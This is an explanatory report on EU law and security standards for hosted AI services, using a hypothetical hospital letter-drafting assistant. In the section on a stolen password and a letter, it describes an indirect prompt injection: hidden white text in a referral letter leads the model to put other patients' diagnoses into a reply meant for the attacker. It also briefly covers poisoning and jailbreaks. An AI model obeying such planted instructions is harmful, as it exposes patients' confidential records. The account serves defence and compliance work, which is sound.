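# Cybersecurity standards for hosted AI services in the EU and how they protect models and customer data

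## What is a hosted AI service, and what in it needs protection?

A hosted AI service is an AI model or application that runs on a provider's computers and that customers use over a network. Examples include ChatGPT and programming interfaces, or APIs, through which a company's own software sends text to a model and receives text in return. Running a trained model on an input is called inference. Because inference happens on the provider's machines, customers have to send their questions and documents there, and they can seldom inspect those machines. They therefore depend on the provider's security and on whatever evidence the provider can offer for it.

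As of December 2026, that evidence is uneven in the European Union. Cloud companies have held general security certificates for years, and laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act impose security duties on many of the firms involved. But the European standard that should spell out the AI Act's security requirements is still a draft. The most important assets to protect are the data that customers send and the model. The model consists of learned numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them can run it.

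### A hospital and its suppliers

A hypothetical German hospital group buys a hosted AI assistant from a software company, the application seller. The hospitals' doctors use the assistant to search patient letters and draft replies to family doctors and other clinics. The seller runs its software at a cloud host, which also operates the language model. Another company, the model maker, trained the model and supplies its weights to the host.

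Copies of patient letters go from the hospital's archive into a searchable collection, called the retrieval store, in the seller's part of the cloud. When a doctor asks a question, the assistant combines it with passages from the letters, and the model uses both to write a draft. The doctor corrects and signs the draft before it leaves the hospital. The seller has also fine-tuned the model, meaning trained it further, on a set of the hospital group's old letters so that drafts match the house style. No patient data goes to the model maker. Under the AI Act, the seller is the provider of the AI system and the hospital group is its deployer. Under the GDPR, the group is the controller, which decides why and how to process personal data, and the seller and the cloud host are processors acting on its behalf.

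Real hospitals already use comparable tools. Berlin's Charité ran a six-month test of Microsoft software that documents conversations between doctors and patients, according to Gesund.at's *Charité setzt KI-gestützte Software ein* (2025). *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes a closer match to the assistant here, at a European university hospital where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. That system runs entirely inside the hospital's own network, so the hospital doesn't have to trust a cloud host but must secure the model server itself.

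### One request, from login to deletion

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant when a patient's blood thinner was last changed, and wants a reply to send to the patient's family doctor. The doctor first signs in with a hospital account. The hospital's identity system stores the login data and a list of the records each staff member may open. The seller's application stores a second credential, an API key, that identifies it to the cloud host. Anyone who obtains the key can send requests in the seller's name.

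The request then travels encrypted to a gateway, a server at the edge of the service that decrypts it, checks the key and limits how much one customer can ask. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, requires developers who offer an API to outsiders to guard against attacks made through it, for instance with rate limits that make a model harder to reverse-engineer. A company other than the service's provider may run the gateway. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has the network company Cloudflare decrypt requests to its European address within the region. In such a setup, one more company handles the doctor's question in readable form.

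The next component is the filters, which check content as it passes through the service. Microsoft, whose Foundry platform hosts models from OpenAI and other makers, checks prompts and outputs for harmful content and says its classifiers store neither. OpenAI scans uploaded images and files for child abuse material and keeps suspected cases for manual review, even if it has otherwise promised the customer to retain nothing.

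The retrieval store supplies the patient's history. DSK's *Orientierungshilfe zu datenschutzrechtlichen Besonderheiten generativer KI-Systeme mit RAG-Methode* (2025), guidance from the joint conference of Germany's data protection authorities, describes how this works. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts each document into short passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The store keeps the vectors and passages together. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it into a vector, a search function finds the passages with the closest vectors, and the system adds their text to the prompt. The system repeats this retrieval for each question without changing the language model.

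The operator of the store can use access rules to let a cardiologist see some letters and a billing clerk see others. Inside a language model, the DSK points out, nobody can control which user gets at which information, so such rules no longer cover the letters that the seller used for fine-tuning. Security also depends on separating tenants, the different customers on shared machines. The Bavarian data protection commissioner, in BayLfD's *AI in a nutshell 1*, sees no risk of internal information reaching other users of the same model as long as the operator isolates or strictly separates tenants and configures the system accordingly.

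The model server holds in memory the weights, the seller's standing instructions (the system prompt), the question, the passages and the unfinished draft. The cloud host operates this server, and its administrators are best placed to reach the contents. Microsoft describes the models as stateless, which means that a prompt does not change the weights. It encrypts customers' fine-tuned models on disk, except while they are deployed and answering requests.

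Some data from a request is kept after the answer is sent. A server can cache the intermediate numbers it computes so that it doesn't have to repeat the work for prompts that begin the same way. OpenAI stores these numbers, encrypted, on the GPU machines for up to 24 hours. It also keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which can contain full prompts and responses, for up to 30 days by default, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The application seller must keep its own logs too, because ETSI requires whoever operates an AI system to record system and user actions for investigating incidents.

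A provider's employees may read some prompts and outputs. At Microsoft, algorithms look for signs of abuse and select a sample of the suspicious prompts and outputs. Other models review the sample, as do authorised employees where necessary. These employees use secured workstations to retrieve individual records after a manager approves, and they are located in the European Economic Area if the model is deployed there. A hospital can apply to have the storage and human review switched off, though automated checks may continue.

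How long providers should keep logs became disputed in August 2026. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, announced that it would require 30 days' retention for its most capable models in order to catch attacks, and expected customers to dislike it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI accepts that some serious risks show only across several interactions, but keeps its promise to eligible API customers that nothing remains after processing. Its alternative sends the company a narrow safety signal without the underlying text, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). However, OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice, and the option never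 covered every feature. Uploaded files, vector stores and fine-tuning jobs stay until the customer deletes them. If a hospital negotiated zero retention but put its patient letters in OpenAI's vector store, OpenAI would still hold the letters until the hospital deleted them.

Deletion is therefore partly the customer's job, and how well it works depends on where the data is held. An operator can find and remove a single letter from a retrieval store, much as from any database. The German authorities regard deleting personal data from a model's weights as an unsolved problem.

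### Three properties and seven assets

Security specialists judge protection by confidentiality, integrity and availability. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the draft standard for the AI Act, takes its definitions of these properties from the international standard ISO/IEC 27000. Confidentiality means that information does not reach unauthorised people or processes. Integrity means that it is accurate and complete. Availability means that authorised users can access it when they need it. The hospital would lose confidentiality if a stranger read a patient's letter, and integrity if someone changed a dose in it. It would lose availability if the assistant failed on a busy morning, though this would be the least harmful of the three as long as doctors could still open the archive by hand.

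Protection also depends on whether data is at rest, in transit or in use. Letters in the store and weights on a disk are at rest, and a question on its way to the gateway is in transit. All of these are in use once the model server computes with them. Ordinary encryption protects data well at rest and in transit, and Microsoft applies it by default to everything customers store. It does not protect data in use, because a processor normally needs unencrypted data to compute.

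ETSI requires developers, operators and those who control the data to keep an inventory of their assets. For the hospital's assistant it would look roughly like this:

| Asset | In the hospital's case | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The doctor's question, with a patient's name | Learn a diagnosis |
| Documents in the retrieval store | Patient letters, cut into passages | Read the archive, or plant false findings |
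| Output | The draft reply | Slip a wrong dose or another patient's data into a letter |
| System prompt | The seller's standing instructions | Study the assistant's rules, or change every answer at once |
| Fine-tuning data | Old letters used to adapt the model | Read a second copy of the letters, or skew later drafts |
| Model weights | The original model and the adapted version | Run the model elsewhere, without its owner's controls |
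| Credentials and logs | Passwords, API keys, stored conversations | Pose as a user, or read past requests |

Loss of the weights hurts the model maker first, but nearly everything else on the list belongs to the hospital or describes its patients.

### Who answers for which part

With four companies involved, each can blame another after an incident. Cloud companies have long addressed this with shared responsibility, a written division of security tasks between host and customer, and several have extended it to AI. Microsoft separates the platform that runs the model, the application built on it, and the way people use it. Whoever performs a task generally secures it, and the customer's share of the tasks depends on what it buys. Microsoft operates the whole stack for finished products such as Copilot, while customers who build on its Azure platform share the work of design, tuning and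 integration.

The most detailed public scheme is the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group. It assigns accountability for each part of a prompt. If the customer buys a finished application, the customer is accountable for what its users type, and the application's developer is accountable for the system prompt and the retrieved documents. If the customer rents only computing infrastructure, the customer is accountable for all three. In both cases, the model maker remains accountable for the safety instructions built into the model.

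CoSAI tests the scheme on a chatbot that an attacker has manipulated into revealing personal data from a connected database. If the same attack happened at the hospital, the model maker would be responsible for the model's susceptibility to such manipulation and for documenting the weakness. The cloud host would be responsible for the isolation between tenants that limits the damage. The application seller should have checked inputs and restricted which letters the assistant could fetch. The hospital should have classified its data, decided what the assistant was allowed to see and prepared for incidents.

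This way of dividing the work is useful but has two weaknesses. CoSAI says every component should have exactly one accountable party, yet its own tables mark many entries as shared, including the retrieved documents on a rented platform. CoSAI also leaves the consequences of failure to law and contracts, so a hospital that wants to hold its seller to the division has to write it into their agreement.

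### Laws, standards, certificates and reports

Several kinds of document relate to these duties, and sales material often conflates them. A law binds everyone within its scope. For example, Article 15(5) of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems, meaning those used for sensitive purposes or in regulated products that the Act lists. Such laws give little technical detail, so the European Commission asks standards bodies to supply it in harmonised standards. Once the Commission has cited a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities treat the company as meeting the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may take another approach but must then show that its measures meet those requirements.

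The CEN-CENELEC draft is a candidate for this role. The two bodies sent it to their national members for comment in May 2026, with a warning on the cover that it is not yet a European Standard. Nobody can claim a presumption of conformity from it. ETSI's baseline has been a finished European Standard since December 2025. It is voluntary, and companies follow it by choice or because a customer's contract requires it.

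Certificates and audit reports cover a particular organisation or service. An accredited body issues an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate to confirm that an organisation manages information security according to that international standard, within a stated scope. A SOC 2 report contains an auditor's opinion on a service's controls, either on one date (Type 1) or over a period (Type 2). CoSAI recommends that customers ask cloud hosts for a Type 2 report, and ask model makers for documentation of the model and its training data and for the results of simulated attacks. A hospital that collects only the host's certificates learns little about how the model behaves under attack.

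A code of practice sets out how companies can meet a legal duty, and signing it is voluntary. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is for makers of general-purpose AI models.

### A stolen password and a letter with orders in it

CEN-CENELEC's draft covers only attacks that arise from the nature of AI systems, and leaves what CEN-CENELEC call conventional cybersecurity to existing standards. The hospital faces both kinds of attack. In a conventional attack, a criminal tricks a doctor into revealing a password, signs in and reads whatever that doctor is allowed to read. The assistant works as its makers intended, but the criminal is using it instead of the doctor. The hospital can require a second login factor, spot the unusual sign-in in its logs and lock the account.

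The other attack starts with an ordinary-looking referral letter. An attacker posing as a family doctor sends it to the hospital with a line in tiny white type that says to include other recent patients' diagnoses in any reply. The letter enters the retrieval store with the rest of the post. Weeks later, an authorised doctor asks the assistant to draft a reply to the referral. The search function retrieves the passage containing the hidden line, and the model receives it in the same stream of text as the doctor's request. If the model treats the line as an instruction, and the assistant can access the other records, the draft will contain those patients' diagnoses and be addressed to the attacker, ready for the doctor to sign. CEN-CENELEC call this indirect prompt injection because the instructions arrive inside data rather than from the user.

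No one stole a password or broke an access rule, so the login records look normal and locking an account would not help. The hospital has to find the letter and remove it from the store, but the model will still be just as vulnerable to similar letters.

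## Which EU laws require a hosted AI service to be secure?

Five EU laws set security requirements for hosted AI services, and each has its own test for whom it covers. Whether the AI Act's security rules apply depends mainly on what a system is for. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's general cybersecurity law, applies by sector and company size. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms and affects their suppliers largely through contracts, while the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers makers of software and hardware products. The GDPR applies wherever a service handles personal data. Only the AI Act lists attacks specific to AI, and nobody has to comply with that list before December 2027.

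### The attacks in Article 15

The list is in Article 15(5), which binds providers of high-risk AI systems. They need not be European: the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places such a system on the EU market. The official wording, in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires the system to withstand outsiders who exploit its weaknesses to change how people use it, what it produces or how well it works. The provider's defences must suit the risks and, where appropriate, deal with these problems:

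- **Data poisoning:** someone manipulates the training data, for instance by slipping false letters into the set used for fine-tuning.
- **Model poisoning:** someone tampers with a pre-trained component, such as the original weights, before the seller builds on it.
- **Adversarial examples, or model evasion:** someone designs an input to make the model err.
- **Confidentiality attacks:** someone extracts secrets, for instance with questions that draw out letters the model memorised.
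- **Model flaws:** the article does not define these.

The list doesn't mention prompt injection, but the general duty seems wide enough to cover it, because the sender of the referral letter with the hidden line is an outsider who exploits a weakness to change the assistant's output. The European Commission also reads the Act this way. Its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) includes prompt injection and poisoning among the risks that companies must assess and mitigate under the Act.

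A doctor who talks the assistant into revealing records is a harder case, because the article refers to "unauthorised third parties" and the doctor has a valid account. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) places jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safety rules, closer to cybersecurity than to the Act's separate requirement of robustness. The paper distinguishes the two requirements by intent. If a badly scanned letter leads the assistant to misread a dose, the robustness requirement in Article 15(4) applies, but if someone forged the letter to cause that error, the cybersecurity requirement in Article 15(5) does.

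The article also doesn't specify how much resilience is enough. Nolte and colleagues point out that it requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle without defining "consistent" or "lifecycle". They also note that the duty applies to whole systems, whereas most technical research tests models on their own. Applying the duty to whole systems probably helps application sellers, because a seller that cannot make the model immune to hidden instructions can still restrict which letters the assistant may fetch, and that restriction is part of the system's resilience. Under Recital 76 of the Act, providers should also consider the underlying computing infrastructure, so a seller could not ignore weaknesses at its cloud host.

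### When the hospital's assistant would be high-risk

An AI system has to meet Article 15 only if the Act classifies it as high-risk. Running the system remotely does not affect its classification. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, confirm that a remote service can be high-risk. A system can fall into the high-risk class through product safety law or through a list of sensitive uses.

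Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the safety laws listed in Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of such a product, and the product requires a conformity assessment by an independent body. Annex I covers medical devices, which include software that its maker intends for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The seller describes the assistant as a tool for searching letters and drafting replies, which is probably not enough to make it a medical device. It probably would be one if the seller advertised that it recommends doses or warns of dangerous drug combinations. AI medical devices in class IIa and above are high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU guidance details how technical and clinical standards converge*, whereas most class I devices and devices that a hospital makes for its own use are not. A tool that would be high-risk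 if a company sold it could therefore fall outside that class if a hospital built it for its own use.

The assistant might also become a component of someone else's device. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) amended the AI Act last summer. It excludes AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or user assistance from the definition of a safety component, unless a failure would endanger health. The European Commission counts incorrect outputs as failures but requires more than a theoretical possibility of harm.

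The other route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes sorting emergency patients by urgency. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) reports that the Commission's draft excludes appointment tools, patient identification systems and software that transcribes emergency calls. Searching and drafting letters looks much more like these excluded uses than like triage.

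The seller could still lose this status with a small change to the product. If one module of a larger system has a listed use, the draft treats the whole system as high-risk, so adding a triage feature for the emergency department would make the letter-drafting part high-risk too. A doctor's review of every draft would not prevent this, because human oversight is required for high-risk systems and does not exempt them. The seller's brochures also matter, because the draft uses marketing material as well as instructions to determine the intended purpose. Osborne Clarke warns that the hospital might take on the developer's obligations if it used the assistant for a new purpose.

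As sold, the assistant is most likely not high-risk. If it were, EU law would require the seller to have not only its own defences but also a written agreement with its suppliers, including the model's supplier, on the information and technical access it needs to comply. Breaking this rule can now lead to a fine.

### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them. It entered into force on 27 July, according to COBALT's *Digital omnibus on AI*. Systems with a use listed in Annex III must now comply from 2 December 2027, and systems covered by product safety law from 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays to standards and national authorities. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service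 updated in October 2026.

The duties apply to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The European Parliament and Council of the EU explain that once one unit has been lawfully marketed, the same relief covers later units of the same type and model, provided the design stays the same. This works well for machines manufactured in identical copies, but a hosted assistant changes whenever its seller swaps the model or rewrites the system prompt. The Parliament and Council give no example of how much change is significant for such a service. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they don't change, which could matter to state-run hospitals.

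The postponement covers only part of the Act. Transparency rules, such as the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI, have applied since 2 August 2026. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on the same date, including the Article 55 duty to secure the most capable models. It can demand access to a model, order its withdrawal from the market or fine its maker up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

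The Omnibus also changed who supervises AI applications. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office now supervises any system built on a general-purpose model if the same corporate group makes both. ChatGPT fits that description because it runs on OpenAI's own models. National authorities still supervise the hospital's assistant, because its seller and its model maker are unrelated companies.

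### NIS2 and the companies that run the service

NIS2 already applies, and it covers more of the hospital's supply chain than the AI Act does. Its 18 sectors include health, digital infrastructure and the management of IT services for other businesses. It generally exempts companies that have fewer than 50 employees and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million. NIS2 is a directive, so member states had to pass national laws to implement it, with a deadline of 17 October 2024. Germany's law took effect in December 2025.

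Article 21 requires organisations to manage risks to the network and information systems they use for their operations or services. Measures must be proportionate and must take account of the state of the art, relevant European and international standards, and cost. At a minimum they include:

- risk analysis, incident handling, backups and crisis management
- security in the supply chain and in the purchase, development and maintenance of systems, including the handling of vulnerabilities
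- regular checks on whether the measures work
- staff training, access control, an inventory of assets, encryption where appropriate, and multi-factor authentication where appropriate

Management must approve and oversee these measures. For essential entities, which are supervised more closely, the maximum fine must be at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Under NIS2, a large hospital group and a large cloud host are both essential entities. The directive defines a cloud computing service as one that gives customers on-demand remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, and its recitals mention software offered as a service. An assistant that many hospitals use over the internet seems to fit this definition, so the application seller would probably count as a cloud provider if it is above the size threshold. The model maker does not run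 the service, but it would be more likely to count as a cloud provider if it sold access through its own API.

Cloud providers must follow more detailed rules than hospitals. Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, in force since November 2024, applies directly to them and to data centres, managed service providers, online marketplaces, search engines, social networks and several other digital businesses. Its annex spells out Article 21 in 13 groups of requirements. For example, a cloud host must divide its network into zones according to risk, log and monitor activity, test its security, apply patches within a reasonable time and review access rights at planned intervals. Some requirements apply only "where appropriate" or "to the extent feasible", but a company that omits one for this reason must document why.

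These rules cover the stolen doctor's password well, but they do not mention data poisoning or prompt injection. NIS2 does define security broadly, as the ability to resist events that compromise the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of the services that systems offer. A planted letter that makes the assistant disclose other patients' diagnoses compromises confidentiality. A supervisor could therefore reasonably ask the seller whether it considered such letters in its risk analysis, though the annex contains no test that either could use to judge the answer.

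NIS2 also indirectly affects suppliers that are too small to fall under it. A hospital covered by NIS2 must consider each direct supplier's specific vulnerabilities and the quality of its security and development practices. A seller with 20 employees may have no NIS2 duties of its own but still be required to meet most of them under its contract with the hospital.

### Banks and their suppliers

DORA has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial businesses since 17 January 2025, and it replaces NIS2's risk-management rules for them. The hospital group is not a financial firm, so DORA does not cover its contract. If the seller offered the same assistant to a bank for answering customers' letters, DORA would affect the contract, even though most of its duties fall on the bank.

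Article 30 lists what the contract must contain. The seller would have to state where it processes and stores data, commit to protecting the data's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and ensure the bank can recover its data if the seller goes bankrupt. It would also have to help the bank during an incident, free of charge or at a price agreed beforehand, and cooperate with the bank's supervisors.

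Stricter terms apply if the assistant supports a critical or important function, meaning one whose failure would materially harm the bank's finances or the continuity of its services. Drafting replies to routine complaints would rarely qualify, while screening payments for fraud probably would. The bank then needs unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. The supplier must have a tested contingency plan, take part in any simulated attacks the bank has to run, and provide a transition period long enough for the bank to move elsewhere. A small company that rents its model from a large host may struggle to grant these audit rights, because it can pass on only the access the host gives it.

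DORA adds direct oversight of the technology suppliers on which Europe's financial system depends most. The three European financial supervisory authorities named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An overseer can demand documents, inspect premises and issue recommendations. A supplier that refuses to cooperate risks daily penalties of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for up to six months. The first list contained no company whose main business is making AI models. Article 30 governed a bank's contract whether the bank used a model through Microsoft's cloud or bought the same model directly from such a company, but only Microsoft was under direct oversight.

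### Apps that depend on a server

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates products with digital elements, meaning software and hardware that connect to a device or network. A manufacturer must design a product according to its cybersecurity risks, sell it with secure default settings and without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and supply security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years. The law applies in full from 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since September 2026.

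The Cyber Resilience Act covers a hosted service when it counts as a product's "remote data processing". This means processing at a distance for which the manufacturer designed the software, or had it designed under its responsibility, and without which the product could not perform one of its functions. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the examples of a cloud service for managing a smart lock and one that stores recordings from a connected camera.

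Whether the CRA covers the hospital's assistant therefore depends on how doctors reach it. If they use it only through a web browser, it is a pure online service, which generally falls under NIS2 instead. If the seller supplies an app or a plug-in for the hospital's record system, that software is a product. The seller's server software, including the code that searches the retrieval store, then counts as remote data processing because the app or plug-in cannot answer questions without it. It is less certain whether the language model also counts. A standard model service that the cloud host developed for all its customers was not designed under the seller's responsibility, so it probably fails the first test. The version that the seller fine-tuned on the hospital's letters is more likely to count as the seller's work.

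The first European standard supporting the CRA appeared on 18 November 2026, and the European Commission expects more than 30 in all. This standard sets out general principles for managing a product's security from design to the end of its life, including the cloud functions that are part of the product. It covers products generally and has no specific provisions for language models. Its publication alone does not give manufacturers a presumption of conformity.

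Providers of high-risk AI systems that are also CRA products can use one set of evidence to meet the cybersecurity requirements of both the CRA and the AI Act. Such a system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act if it satisfies the CRA's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. This rule was already in Article 12 of the CRA, and the Omnibus repeated it in a new paragraph of Article 42 of the AI Act. Secure updates and a list of software components are not enough. Under Recital 77 of the AI Act, the risk assessment should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. The rule covers only cybersecurity, so Article 15's accuracy and robustness requirements still apply.

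The seller of the hospital's assistant might not be able to use this shortcut, because the CRA excludes products that fall under the Medical Device Regulation. The seller would lose the shortcut if the assistant became high-risk because it was a medical device. The seller could still use it if a triage feature made the assistant high-risk without making it a medical device, and the assistant was supplied as an app.

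### Pending proposals and the July Action Plan

Several of these laws may change again. In November 2025, alongside its proposal on AI, the Commission proposed a second omnibus, on data, that would amend the GDPR and create a single entry point for reporting incidents under several laws. In January 2026, it proposed a cybersecurity package that would revise the EU's cybersecurity certification law and adjust NIS2. Both were still proposals in mid-2026, with no sign of adoption since. The adopted Omnibus on AI amends only the AI Act and the EU's regulations on aviation safety and machinery, so the existing duties under NIS2, DORA, the CRA and the GDPR still apply.

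The Action Plan that the Commission presented on 7 July 2026 adds no binding security duty for hosted services. Euronews described the plan as mostly recommendations in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026). The plan mainly addresses a different problem, which is that AI helps attackers find and exploit weaknesses in ordinary software faster than defenders can repair them. The Commission wants operators in critical sectors to patch more quickly and asks member states to consider the risks of advanced AI when they supervise companies under NIS2.

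Some of the planned work could still help a hospital or its suppliers. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, is to issue guidance on protection against AI-powered attacks and on the secure use of AI in defence. By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are also due to develop a platform where organisations can test AI for cybersecurity tasks without exposing real systems. In 2027 the Commission plans to support a European body that would evaluate AI models and their makers' safeguards. This body will not certify compliance with the AI Act. Its work concerns the risks of powerful models, so it would not tell the hospital whether its own assistant resists hidden instructions.

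### What binds an ordinary assistant

An assistant outside the high-risk class has almost no AI-specific security duties, with two exceptions. First, if its model is among the most capable general-purpose models, Article 55 requires the model's maker to secure it, but that duty does not cover the seller's retrieval store. Second, since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned systems that foreseeably produce child abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, unless the provider has reasonable and adequate safeguards. The European Parliament and Council of the EU expect those safeguards to take account of users who try to get around them. The ban applies to an ordinary image generator whatever its risk class, but has no practical effect on a hospital assistant that only writes letters.

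General law covers much of the rest. Article 32 of the GDPR requires both controllers and processors to protect personal data with measures appropriate to the risk. The hidden-line attack would send patients' diagnoses to a stranger, so the hospital, the seller and the cloud host would each have to defend the precautions they took. Like NIS2, the GDPR takes the state of the art into account, so companies will find it harder to justify leaving out defences against prompt injection as these become common. NIS2 also refers to European standards, which gives supervisors a reason to look at ETSI's voluntary baseline too.

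This protection has gaps. Suppose a company with 20 employees sells a browser-based assistant to engineering firms, and an attacker plants a document that changes the load limits in the assistant's answers. The company is too small for NIS2 and supplies no product covered by the CRA. The altered figures are not personal data, so the GDPR does not cover them, and the AI Act does not class the tool as high-risk. The customers' best protection is their contract with the company, together with any NIS2 duties of their own.

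Larger services that handle personal data have difficulty proving that their security is adequate. NIS2 and the GDPR can make a company responsible for a successful prompt injection, but neither specifies which tests to run or how many failures are acceptable. A hospital buying an assistant today has to put such requirements into the contract.

The table gives the position in December 2026.

| Law | Who must comply | Security duty | Date |
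|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Resist attacks, including poisoning and manipulated inputs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses; 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Makers of the most capable general-purpose models | Secure the model and its physical infrastructure | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, Article 5 as amended | Providers of systems that could foreseeably make banned sexual material | Have reasonable safeguards, including against foreseeable misuse | 2 December 2026 |
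| NIS2, Article 21 | Mostly medium-sized and large organisations in 18 sectors | Manage risks to systems, services and supply chain | October 2024 under the directive; December 2025 in Germany |
| Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 | Cloud providers and other digital businesses under NIS2 | Meet 13 groups of detailed requirements | November 2024 |
| DORA | Financial firms; suppliers through contracts, and critical suppliers through oversight | Agree security, audit and exit terms | 17 January 2025 |
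| CRA | Manufacturers of connected products, including their remote data processing | Design securely, handle vulnerabilities and supply updates | 11 December 2027; reporting since 11 September 2026 |
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors of personal data | Protect the data in proportion to the risk | 25 May 2018 |

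## What do ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports prove?

A hospital that asks a supplier for evidence of its security usually receives an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, a SOC 2 report or both. These documents are useful evidence about passwords, backups and staff access, but a company can obtain either one without anyone testing whether its AI model follows instructions hidden in a letter it processes.

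### How a company earns an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate

ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for an information security management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its security risks. The current edition is meant for organisations of every type and size, so it prescribes a process and leaves most technical choices to each organisation (ISO/IEC, 2022).

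To get a certificate, the seller of the hospital's assistant first sets the scope, meaning the sites, teams and services that its management system covers. The seller has to consider its dependence on other organisations, such as the cloud host, and put the scope in writing, but it can still choose a narrow scope. A certificate for software development at its Munich office might not cover the servers that run the assistant.

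The seller then assesses its risks. It decides how much risk it will accept and lists what could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the information in scope. For each risk, it names an owner and estimates the likelihood and consequences. A careful seller would list both the stolen password and the referral letter with the hidden line. The standard mentions neither, so whether the seller lists the letter depends on how much it and its auditor know about AI.

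Next, the seller decides which controls it needs, then checks them against Annex A, a reference list of 93 organisational, human, physical and technical controls, to make sure it hasn't missed any it needs. The seller may leave out Annex A controls it doesn't need and add its own. Annex A has no control written for language models. A limit on which letters the assistant can fetch would fit under access control, but the seller would probably have to add a filter for hidden instructions itself.

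The seller records its choices in a statement of applicability, which lists the necessary controls, the reasons for them and whether each is in place, and justifies every exclusion from Annex A. A customer can learn much more from this statement than from the certificate, and some providers share it. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, for example, lists one among its documents.

Finally, the risk owners approve a plan and accept the remaining risk. The seller could record that hidden instructions will sometimes get through, accept this and still earn the certificate, because auditors use the standard to assess whether a company meets "the organization's own information security requirements". Customers can influence those requirements, since the seller has to consider what they and other interested parties require, including under contracts. If a hospital's contract covers prompt injection, the auditor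 can ask about it.

To get an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the seller must audit itself and have its management review the results. An accredited certification body then checks the documents in one visit and daily practice in another. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit every year. Auditors look at samples, so a certificate is weaker evidence about any one server than about the company's general practices.

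### Additions for the cloud and for personal data

Three related standards cover matters that ISO/IEC 27001 treats only in general terms. ISO/IEC 27017 gives cloud providers and customers guidance on security, and ISO (2026) published its second edition in July. According to ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27017*, a consultancy's commentary, the new edition adds four controls to the 93 general ones. Two cover how the provider and customer divide responsibilities, and one covers detecting unauthorised cloud use. The fourth matters most to the hospital because it requires the host to keep tenants apart in virtual environments.

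ISO does not plan a separate certificate for cloud security. A company that advertises ISO/IEC 27017 certification has usually had an auditor check the extra controls as part of its ISO/IEC 27001 audit. ISO27001security also criticises ISO/IEC 27017 for treating cloud services as involving only one provider and one customer. The hospital's assistant depends on three suppliers, so dividing responsibilities between host and customer would leave out the seller or the model maker.

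ISO/IEC 27018 covers personal data in public clouds when the provider is a processor, as the hospital's cloud host is. ISO (2025) describes it as guidance on handling such data from collection to deletion. ISO/IEC 27701 sets requirements for managing privacy and applies to both controllers and processors. It was an extension of ISO/IEC 27001 until October 2025, but DNV's *Updated version of ISO/IEC 27701 standard released* explains that the new edition stands alone. Customers can no longer assume that a company with an ISO/IEC 27701 certificate also has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate.

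### SOC 2 and the auditor's opinion

SOC 2 is a reporting framework from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The company describes its service and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. The auditor uses criteria in five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Nearly every report covers security, and the company chooses which others to add.

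A SOC 2 Type 1 report assesses only whether the controls were suitably designed. A Type 2 report also assesses whether they worked throughout the period it covers, which is at least three months and usually six to twelve, according to arc42's *SOC 2*. For example, if a company requires administrators to use a second login factor, the auditor for a Type 1 report checks that the company has set up this rule. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also examines a sample of accounts from the whole period and reports any that lacked the second factor.

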